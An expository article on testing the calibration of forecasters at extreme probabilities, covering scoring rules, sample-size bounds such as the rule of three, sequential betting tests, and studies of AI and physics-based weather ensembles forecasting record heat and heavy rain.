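# Checking the calibration of superhuman predictors at extreme probabilities when few outcomes are known

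## Calibration near 0% and 100%, and how many outcomes a check needs

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The idea applies to anything that issues probabilities, including a doctor, a statistical formula, a forensic laboratory that reports on a DNA match and a language model that attaches a confidence to each answer. Checking calibration requires ground truth, which is the known outcome or, in a simulation, the known true probability. A forecast is resolved when its outcome is known, and a calibration check essentially counts how often the events happened among resolved forecasts.

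A few hundred known outcomes allow a fairly good check of probabilities in the middle of the scale. Extreme probabilities, usually those below 1% or above 99%, are harder to check. If a system gives answers with 99.9% confidence, its stated error rate is one in a thousand. Someone who checks 200 such answers will probably find no errors, and would still probably find none if the true error rate were twice the stated one.

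Calibration at extreme probabilities is hardest to check when the predictor is better than the people who oversee it. They can't judge a forecast of 99.9% on its merits, as someone who knew the subject better than the predictor could. They have to rely on outcomes, or on some substitute for them, so they need to know how many outcomes are enough.

### The reliability diagram

*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal definition, which requires that, for every value of t, the event happens with probability t among the cases where the prediction is t. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a looser version, in which the predictions for a finite set of events must add up to the number of events that occur. A thousand predictions of 0.1% meet this looser definition if exactly one event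 happens. Calibration in this sense is useful to someone who insures a thousand identical machines and wants to know how many will break but does not mind which.

The standard plot for checking calibration is the reliability diagram. To make one, the analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, then plots how often the events in each bin happened against the bin's average forecast. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. Using more bins leaves fewer forecasts in each, and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that sparsely filled bins mislead. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, applied a popular bin-based test to predictions of credit card default in Taiwan. For a single prediction method, different reasonable bins gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so an analyst could have chosen the test's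 result by choosing the bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, replace hand-picked bins with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve to the outcomes, so the bins are determined from the data.

That makes the diagram stable, but it adds no data in the corners. Ten bins of equal width put a forecast of 91% in with one of 99.9%. A separate bin for 99.9% that holds 200 forecasts will show 100% if nothing fails and 99.5% if one thing does, and neither result would be surprising. (Forecasts of quantities, such as millimetres of rain, call for a separate notion of tail calibration, which Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) define in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* and which the weather records will illustrate.)

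### Calibrated and uninformative

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If ten of 10,000 machine parts will fail, the base rate, meaning the frequency of failure in the whole population, is 0.1%. One forecaster gives every part a 0.1% chance of failing. Another gives a 5% chance to 100 parts, five of which fail, and about a 0.05% chance to the other 9,900, five of which also fail. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps a mechanic decide which parts to inspect.

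Statisticians call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, describe the forecaster's aim as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. Some calibration measures instead reward forecasts that are less sharp. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example using expected calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, a forecaster who always says 50% gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. But a forecaster who states the exact true probability in each case gets an error of at least one third, because no two forecasts are the same and the measure compares each with a single outcome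 of 0 or 1. Forecasters can also pass some calibration tests with no knowledge of the subject, a problem discussed later in connection with guardrails for AI agents.

### Two scores, and what they register in the tail

Scores that combine calibration with sharpness avoid this problem. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. Lower is better for both. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows how to split the average of any proper score into parts for miscalibration, discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events from non-events) and the uncertainty of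 the events themselves.

The Brier and log scores differ sharply near 0% and 100%. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score exceeds the best attainable one by (p − q)². For the log score, the excess is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| Forecast | Truth | Excess Brier score | Excess log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
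| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.0204 |

The Brier penalty for saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% is less than a hundredth of the penalty for saying 60% for a fair coin, and it stays the same if the forecast and the true probability are swapped. But the first error leaves people with ten times as many failures as they prepared for, while the reverse error only makes them too careful. Under the log score, the penalty for the tail error is similar in size to the penalty for the coin error, and it is twice as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. In the machine parts example, the forecaster who finds the risky hundred beats the one who repeats the base rate by 2.4% on the Brier score and by about a fifth on the log score.

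Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event that happens once in a thousand trials. A forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than a forecast of one in 400, even though zero means the event is impossible and one in 400 is a reasonable estimate of a small probability. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, confirm the pattern but conclude only that the log score suits alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may be adequate where overconfidence is less dangerous.

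Jewson's argument for the log score is the stronger one at extreme probabilities, but the log score becomes infinite after one failure of a 100% forecast, and a few events dominate it. For example, when the forecast is 0.1% and the true probability is 1%, nearly all of the expected log score comes from the 1% of cases in which the event happens.

A better score does not make up for missing outcomes either. Serafini and colleagues compare a constant forecast of 0.1% with one a third as large, over 10,000 regions that may each have an earthquake. With 95% confidence intervals, the data favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 regions have an earthquake, and the lower forecast only if fewer than two do. These limits are the same for both scores because the count of regions with earthquakes contains all the evidence. If 0.1% is the true rate, the expected count is ten, and the actual count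 exceeds 12 only about one time in five. So even 10,000 outcomes would usually be too few to tell which forecast is better.

### The rule of three

The simplest case is a record with no failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failures in n trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces this rule of three in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use in drug safety, where a trial without a given side effect does not show that the drug never causes it.

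*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives an exact limit for small samples in early clinical trials. If an event occurs in none of n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies this to the evaluation of AI systems. With no false alarms among 20 components, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 13.9%, and with none among 54, it is 5.4%.

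Supporting a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000 straight successes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 2,995 and compares it with the test sets developers use to check whether a language model can be made to produce harmful output. One widely used set has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output for one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of producing none on the whole set.

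The figure of 3,000 trials is also the minimum, because it assumes no failures. One failure raises it to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. A system whose failure rate is exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs a much lower failure rate than the one claimed. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The bound also applies only to the kind of case that the tester sampled. As Kaur points out, a clean result on test prompts places no limit on failures in real use unless something links the two populations.

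### Telling one small rate from another

An upper bound doesn't show whether the stated probability is right. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% and we worry that the true probability is 0.2%. A test for this has to limit both the chance of rejecting a correct forecast and the chance of accepting a wrong one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sets up the same problem for AI systems in safety-related uses, where the required failure rate is small and the analyst hopes to show that the actual rate is about half of it.

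With a 5% risk of the first error (a one-sided test) and a 20% risk of the second (80% power), the usual normal approximation is

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the claimed rate and p₁ the feared one. For 0.1% and 0.2% this gives about 8,000 resolved forecasts. The test then comes down to whether the number of failures looks more like 8 or more like 16. If the burden of proof lies the other way, so that the analyst presumes 0.2% until the data show 0.1%, the figure rises to about 10,000. Each further nine in the claim multiplies everything by ten: telling 0.01% from 0.02% takes some 80,000 forecasts.

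A test for any kind of miscalibration, anywhere on the scale, needs even more outcomes. Hu and colleagues prove that the smallest error such a test can reliably detect shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes. At that rate, detecting an error of a tenth of a percentage point takes on the order of a million outcomes. The thousands mentioned above are enough only because the analyst is checking one small region, where outcomes vary little.

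### Why correlated outcomes raise the numbers

All these figures assume independent outcomes, but real outcomes are often correlated. A hundred forecasts about one election may all be right or all wrong depending on a single polling error, in which case they provide little more information than one forecast.

The standard correction divides the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. In Kaur's example of test prompts written from shared templates, 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. The 3,000 successes required then rise to about 10,000, and the 8,000 forecasts to about 27,000. The correction is approximate for rare events, but clustering always makes a clean record more likely at a given failure rate, and so less informative.

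What the tester counts also matters. Kaur's example is the published safety data for Claude 2, an early language model from Anthropic. The developers gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each and flagged four prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate among the 1,640 responses because the developers did not report how many were harmful.

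### Betting against a forecaster

Conventional tests are also valid only if the analyst fixes the number of forecasts in advance. People who monitor a forecaster instead test again whenever something seems wrong, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) developed tests that don't require a fixed number of forecasts in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. They use e-values, quantities that average at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, so a large value is evidence against calibration.

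Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, explains the idea as a wager. A sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and, before each outcome, bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecaster's probabilities imply. If those probabilities are right, no strategy makes money on average. Multiplying the stake many times over is therefore evidence against the forecaster, and a larger multiple is stronger evidence. Each multiple is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome under the sceptic's hypothesis divided by its probability under the forecaster's.

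In Henzi and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no events, a sceptic who backs a failure rate q against the forecaster's claimed rate P multiplies the stake by q/P after each failure and by (1 − q)/(1 − P) after each success. For example, a sceptic who backs 1% against a claimed 0.1% multiplies the stake by 10 after each failure and by 0.991 after each success. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, since 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 comes to 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The sceptic can therefore check the stake after every outcome and stop as soon as it reaches that level.

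Two failures in 100 forecasts give 10 × 10 × 0.991⁹⁸, or about 41, which is well above the threshold. Any two failures within the first 179 forecasts are enough to cross it.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the logarithm of the sceptic's stake grows by an average of 0.0141 per forecast, which equals the excess log score in the table. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the sceptic needs about 210 forecasts on average to multiply the stake by 20.

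A sceptic who bets against a false claim can still lose money by backing a rate too far from the truth. This happens, for example, if the claim is 0.1%, the truth is 0.2% and the sceptic backs 1%. Henzi and colleagues deal with this by letting the sceptic revise the bet based on earlier outcomes, but the resulting test is less sensitive than the classical one in ordinary use.

Grob and colleagues used betting tests on inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and found that calibration failures were concentrated in episodes such as the global financial crisis. Tests on the full sample often missed these failures, because an overestimate in one period can cancel an underestimate in another. Forecasts that look further ahead need a stricter test because successive forecasts overlap. For monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead, one of their procedures tracks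 twelve separate stakes and rejects calibration only when the average of the stakes' highest values reaches about 135.

### Quick to refute, slow to confirm

False near-certainty can be detected quickly. A single failure disproves a forecast of exactly 100%, and if events forecast at 99.9% actually happen 99% of the time, a few hundred forecasts are enough to show the error.

Now suppose that the 99.9% is correct. About 330 straight successes cut the stake of the sceptic who backed a 1% failure rate to a twentieth. That is strong evidence against 1% but only weak evidence against 0.2%. A second sceptic, who backs 0.2%, loses only 0.1% of the stake at each success and doubles it at each failure. If failures occur at the claimed rate of 0.1%, it takes about 9,700 forecasts on average to cut this stake to a twentieth. Confirming the claim therefore takes more outcomes than refuting a badly wrong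 one, because every other rate that would matter has to be excluded. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on object detection for automated driving, includes this difference in its test rules. The minimum of about three divided by the permitted rate applies to showing that a detector meets its limit, whereas a few recordings with many errors can show that it does not.

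However, refutation is quick only when the claim is badly wrong. If the truth is 0.2%, even a sceptic who backs exactly that rate needs about 7,700 forecasts on average. A second qualification comes from Kaur's comparison of a given harm rate with half that rate on 520 prompts. A clean record is good evidence for the lower rate only when the higher rate would be expected to produce failures, which it seldom would at extreme probabilities. When the higher rate is 1%, a clean record provides 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower one (one bit doubles the odds). Even a single failure favours the lower rate, since the higher rate would produce about five. When the higher rate is 0.1%, a clean record provides only 0.375 bits for the lower rate, while a single failure provides 0.625 bits for the higher one. At one in 100,000, a clean record provides 0.004 bits for the lower rate and a single failure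 almost a full bit for the higher one.

Every calculation so far assumes that outcomes keep arriving, but in practice there are three problems. Some outcomes are rare, so even a long record of heat waves or of a language model's answers contains few failures to count. Others come too late to be useful, such as whether humans go extinct by 2100. And people never observe some outcomes, such as whether an action blocked by a guardrail would have done any harm.

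## Weather forecasts of record heat and heavy rain

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, at thousands of places at once, so they have more outcomes to check against than any other forecasters of rare events. Most weather centres produce probabilities by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs form an ensemble, and forecasters take the share of runs that exceed 40°C as the probability of exceeding 40°C. An ensemble, or a smooth curve fitted to it, gives a probability distribution over all possible temperatures or amounts of rain. Checking forecasts of extremes means checking the far end, or tail, of this distribution.

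### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually judge forecasts after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to prison because they had not warned the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. (The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.) Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that this habit favours forecasters who predict disaster every day, because false alarms don't count when only the days with a disaster are evaluated.

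A simulation shows how scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster knows and a part that nobody can know. The unknowable part accounts for two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster predicts the known part, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to that prediction every time, a gross error given that the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 outcomes, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, it is 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. The ranking reverses in the same way under the log score when both forecasters state full probability distributions.

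This happens because extreme outcomes are usually due partly to luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67, because the rest came from the unknowable part. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which happens to be closer. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same effect in a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday. When the manager checks whether anyone predicted the demand well on such days, even a calibrated forecast will look too low. The effect weakens as outcomes become more predictable. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the extreme outcomes once the unknowable part is small.

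Analysts can avoid the trap by sorting cases by forecast rather than by outcome. They can also score every day but count only part of each forecast. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as the chance of more than 1 mm of rain or more than 2 mm. Its threshold-weighted version counts only the thresholds above a chosen level, so a false alarm on a dry day still worsens the score. The extremist then returns to last place, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. But someone who knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes gets 0.019, so the perfect forecaster's extra knowledge barely improves the score.

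### A wrong tail with an almost perfect score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under every proper scoring rule, a forecaster can give far too much probability to remote outcomes and still get an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

The proof mixes a small share λ of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. The expected score then worsens by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a number that does not depend on λ, so the penalty approaches zero as λ does. But the tail is wrong however small λ is, because far enough out nearly all the probability comes from the heavy-tailed part.

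For example, suppose the true chance of more than x mm of rain in a day is e^(−x/10), which makes the chance of more than 200 mm about two in a billion. A forecaster gives this distribution 99.9% of the weight and gives the other 0.1% to a distribution in which the chance of more than x mm is 1/(1 + x/10)². The forecast chance of more than 200 mm is then about 1,100 times too high. Yet the expected log score worsens by at most 0.001 nats, because the forecast density is everywhere at least 99.9% of the true one. The log score was preferable to the Brier score at extreme probabilities in the previous section, but here it too barely penalises a large error in the tail. Allen and colleagues showed that combining several scoring rules does not get around the theorem.

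The result matters less for questions nearer the middle of the distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb note that most users want something like a high quantile, such as the amount of rain exceeded on one day in 1,000, and scores can assess quantiles. But scores mainly serve to rank forecasts, and checking whether a stated chance of heavy rain is right requires a different tool.

### How to test a tail

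Allen and colleagues designed tail calibration to check forecasts of extreme weather. The analyst picks a high threshold, such as 10 mm of rain in a day, and checks how often outcomes exceed it and by how much.

The occurrence ratio checks the forecast frequency of outcomes above a threshold t by dividing the number of such outcomes by the sum of their forecast probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 days a 2% chance of more than 10 mm of rain, the probabilities add up to 20. If more than 10 mm falls on 30 of those days, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecaster has understated the risk. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster has overstated it.

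The test of severity builds on the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the actual outcome. If 12 mm of rain falls and the forecast gave a 70% chance of 12 mm or less, the PIT value is 0.7. Over many calibrated forecasts the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes should land in each tenth of the forecast distribution. The excess PIT applies the same idea to the part of the distribution above t. For an outcome y above t, where F(y) is the forecast probability of y or less, it is

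z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Suppose the forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 10 mm and a 2% chance of more than 20 mm, and exactly 20 mm fell. Then z = (0.98 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.8, so 80% of the probability the forecast gave to more than 10 mm was for amounts between 10 and 20 mm. Heavy rain is heavier than the forecasts implied if the z values bunch near 1, and lighter if they bunch near 0.

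A forecaster can pass either test and fail the other. One who halves the chance of every amount above 10 mm gets an occurrence ratio of 2, but the z values stay even because the halving cancels out in the formula. Allen and colleagues imagine a forecaster with the opposite problem, who knows how often calm and stormy conditions occur but not on which days. The forecast chances of heavy rain add up to the right total, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But most heavy rain falls on stormy days, for which the forecaster has usually predicted milder weather, so the z values far out in the tail pile up near 1.

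Forecasts that are calibrated overall can still fail these tests. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of rainfall every day can pass them, even though the forecasts are uninformative. As with the inflation forecasts, opposite errors in different seasons can cancel out unless the analyst tests each season separately.

Tail calibration is formally defined in the limit as the threshold t rises towards the highest possible value, where there are no data. In practice, the analyst needs a threshold high enough to represent extremes and low enough to leave a usable number of cases.

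### Heavy rain at 112 stations

Allen and colleagues applied the tests to one-day-ahead rain forecasts from the 51-run ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The forecasts covered 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, which gave 81,548 pairs of forecast and outcome. The thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm were near the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier measurements, which implies that roughly 2,400, 800 and 400 outcomes exceeded them.

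The raw ensemble did badly, and its errors grew with the threshold, partly because it gives zero probability to amounts above its wettest run. The researchers therefore also tried post-processing, which corrects a model's output statistically using its past errors. They fitted a logistic distribution, which is common in rain forecasting, and a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. The centre and width of each depended on the ensemble's average and spread, and the researchers chose the settings with the best CRPS on 20 years of past forecasts. The GEV distribution comes from extreme value theory, which researchers also use to extrapolate the rate of rare outputs from language models.

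The logistic version did slightly better on the usual measure, with a CRPS about 1% lower, so anyone choosing between the two on average score would have picked it despite its worse tail. Its tail was too light, meaning it gave too little probability to very heavy rain. At 10 and 15 mm, its p-values were zero to numerical precision on both tests, so calibrated forecasts would almost never produce discrepancies that large by chance.

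The GEV version did much better, though with mixed results:

| Threshold | p-value for occurrence | p-value for severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Allen and colleagues describe these forecasts as tail calibrated, but at the conventional 5% level the forecasts pass only three of the six tests, and never both tests at the same threshold. The p-values are probably too low, because the tests assume independent cases and one storm can bring heavy rain to dozens of stations. The forecasts may therefore be better than they look. But the pass on severity at 15 mm is based on the fewest exceedances, and any test is easier to pass with a small sample.

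### AI models and record heat

A physics-based weather model uses a supercomputer to solve equations for how the atmosphere behaves. An AI weather model is a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and it can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Its training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and often cover 1979 to 2017. A temperature higher than any in those years is a natural test of whether the model can forecast conditions outside its training data.

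Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts of air temperature near the ground from 12 hours to five days ahead, for about 350,000 grid cells on land throughout 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same cell, month and hour. They took the actual weather from ECMWF's analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's state that combines observations with a short forecast. That analysis contained about 796,000 record temperatures in 2022.

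The occurrence ratios and Brier scores below are for forecasts of records three days ahead, while the shares of records hotter than every forecast run cover all lead times.

| Ensemble | Occurrence ratio | Records hotter than every run | Improvement in Brier score over the raw ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 1.48 | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, post-processed | 0.72 | 9–16% | 14% |
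| WeatherGen | about 0.95 | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 0.97 | 9–17% | 24% |

For every 100 records that the raw ensemble's probabilities implied, 148 occurred, compared with 97 for WeatherNext2. The excess PIT values of both AI ensembles were spread almost evenly, so their forecasts of how hot the records would be were reliable too. Post-processing the raw ensemble made its probabilities too high instead of too low, with only 72 records occurring for every 100 implied. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution they fitted has too heavy a tail for record temperatures.

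The time of day affects the first and last columns in opposite ways. All the forecasts start at midnight Greenwich time, and three days later it is night over most of the world's land. The raw ensemble is much better calibrated by day than its occurrence ratio of 1.48 suggests. But the AI ensembles' lead on the Brier score is also larger by day, so a night-time comparison understates it.

The share of records hotter than every run also needs careful interpretation. Even when a record is hotter than every run, the ensemble may have given some chance of a record, because a run can beat the old record and still fall short of the new one. The measure also covers only cases in which a record occurred, so it can favor forecasts that predict too many records, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The post-processed ensemble does as well on it as the AI models, even though it predicts far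 too many records. The AI models' lead on proper scores and their calibration are stronger evidence in their favor.

For London on 19 July 2022, for example, every run of the physics-based ensemble was too cool, both 36 hours and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, WeatherGen in particular, still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

### Why an earlier comparison favoured physics

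Six months earlier, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found that HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run, forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), team member Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

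Wessel and colleagues reply that Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of forecast. The AI models tested were deterministic, so they gave one temperature instead of a distribution. Developers train such models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 41°C and a 70% chance of 36°C, and the old record is 40°C. The average is 37.5°C, so a model that always gives the average never forecasts the record. A single run of a physical model forecasts 41°C about three times in ten. It will correctly forecast some records and raise some false alarms, but an evaluation that covers only days with records doesn't count the false alarms.

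Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, support much of this reply, and the lead author of the contrary study is among them. They ran HRES and three deterministic AI models on the same cases from 2022 and counted hits, misses and false alarms. For heat records the results were:

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
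|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught the most records and also raised the most false alarms. It generally ranked first when the researchers scored only the cases with an observed record. Under a threshold-weighted squared error that covers every case, the AI models did better at longer lead times. That measure also has a bias, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. City officials worried about heat deaths might well prefer the opposite weighting. When Biegert and colleagues corrected each model's systematic errors before scoring, most of the differences shrank. All four models contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less, and they differed mainly in calibration.

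Averaging explains why deterministic AI models forecast too few records, but it does not fully explain why HRES had the smaller squared error on record days. A random draw from the correct distribution has a larger expected squared error than the average of that distribution, even on record days, so HRES must have had some other advantage. For heat, one possible advantage is that it forecast too many records, as the figure of 1.52 suggests. Another is that Biegert and colleagues checked the forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis, which they say slightly favours HRES.

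The evidence now favours AI ensembles for record heat, but it is inconclusive for storms and cold. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. Physics World reports that the researchers who found the opposite are now testing probabilistic AI models too.

### When the ground truth is uncertain

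Every figure on record heat so far depends on an estimate of what the temperature was. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's analysis with ERA5, the other commonly used estimate. ERA5 has about 623,000 records for 2022 and the analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. A disagreement of half a degree hardly matters on ordinary days, but near a record it determines whether the event is counted. If an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases and the observations wrongly report it in another 1 of every 1,000, half of the reported events are false.

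The ranking depends on which dataset is used as the truth. When the researchers used ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores than both AI ensembles for records three days ahead, although the AI ensembles still led twelve hours later, when it is day over most land. Most of the AI models' deficit came from records that exist only in the analysis. The AI models gave these records a high probability, which counts as a success when the analysis is the truth and a false alarm when ERA5 is. Both models had been trained on the analysis in their final stage of training. In 2020, an AI model trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when ERA5 was the truth, but had the worst results of all when the analysis was.

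Forecasts can also be checked against thermometer readings instead of the analysis. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead, and WeatherGen improved on it by 7%. These gains are smaller than the 24% and 21% measured against the analysis at the same lead time. At three and a half days, the station gains were 19% and 16%. The AI ensembles also look worse against the stations than against the analysis. About half of station records were hotter than every AI run, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A grid cell covers hundreds of square kilometres and smooths out local peaks, so a forecast that is calibrated for the cell can still be too cool for a particular street.

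### Repairing the tail after training

Post-processing is meant to correct forecasts, but in both studies it misjudged the tail. The logistic distribution's tail was too light for rain, and the normal distribution's was too heavy for heat. In each case the analyst chose the shape of the distribution and fitted it mostly to ordinary days, so that shape determined the probabilities of extremes.

*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) proposes PostTail, a method that corrects the tail of a forecast directly. It needs only the model's forecasts and a set of known outcomes held out from training. The user first chooses a threshold that matters in practice, such as the load at which a power grid fails.

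PostTail then makes a separate correction for each half of tail calibration. For occurrence, it estimates how often outcomes exceeded the threshold among cases with a given forecast probability p, using a smooth curve with three adjustable numbers:

log-odds of the corrected probability = c + a ln p − b ln(1 − p)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this leaves p unchanged. For severity, PostTail stretches the forecast tail so that the z values of past exceedances would have been evenly distributed. If 30% of past z values were below 0.5, the corrected tail puts about 30% of its probability in what used to be its lower half. PostTail then joins the corrected tail to the original distribution below the threshold, without changing the distribution's shape there.

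Shahroudi and Kull tried this on eight public datasets, including house prices and the strength of concrete, with the threshold at the 90th percentile. Their main measure, which combines occurrence and severity, is the average gap in percentage points between the observed tail and a calibrated one. PostTail reduced this gap modestly, from 17.4 to 13.6 points, while a standard method that corrects the whole distribution at once reduced it only to 16.5. In one group of models, calibration at the threshold improved but the proper scores got worse.

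PostTail's main limit is the number of past exceedances. In simulations with very few of them, it could make calibration worse by correcting chance patterns as if they were errors. Blending the corrected forecast with the original, with more weight on the original when exceedances are few, greatly reduced the harm. The error bound for the severity correction implies that about 740 independent exceedances are needed to estimate the distribution of z values to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. At a threshold that one case in 100 exceeds, this takes about 74,000 forecasts, nearly as many as the whole rain study contained. Correcting forecasts therefore takes about as much evidence as checking them, and testing whether the correction worked requires a separate set of outcomes.

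### Many places, one year of weather

Most of the 796,000 records in the weather archives are not independent, so the archives meet the previous section's demands for data less easily than they seem to. When a heat wave settles over western Europe, thousands of neighbouring cells break their records together, often for several days. If the records came in groups of 2,000 with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect would be about 1,000, and 796,000 records would carry about as much information as 800 independent ones.

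Wessel and colleagues partly account for this by resampling whole blocks of five consecutive days, with each day's grid cells kept together, to calculate their margins of error. WeatherNext2's 24% improvement in the Brier score for records has a 90% interval of 23–26%. But there are only 73 such blocks, all from 2022. The interval therefore reflects how much the result depends on which days of that year were sampled, but not how the models would do in a year with different heat waves. The results for single regions are weaker still. WeatherGen's advantage for records shrinks to 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, where a few events may decide it. Biegert and colleagues treat the scores at different times and places as independent, and they warn that this probably makes their margins of error too narrow.

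More years of data would help, but models change before enough years accumulate to test them. ECMWF has increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022, so calibration results for that year's version may not apply to the current one. Researchers can test an AI model on older weather, but only on years outside its training data.

### A record can be a 60% forecast

An extreme event can have a moderate probability. In a stable climate, a given day would have about a one in 1,200 chance of breaking a record for its place, month and hour, since the years 1979 to 2017 contain roughly that many earlier days for comparison. But on the day before a record is broken, when hot air is already arriving, a good forecaster may put the chance at 60%.

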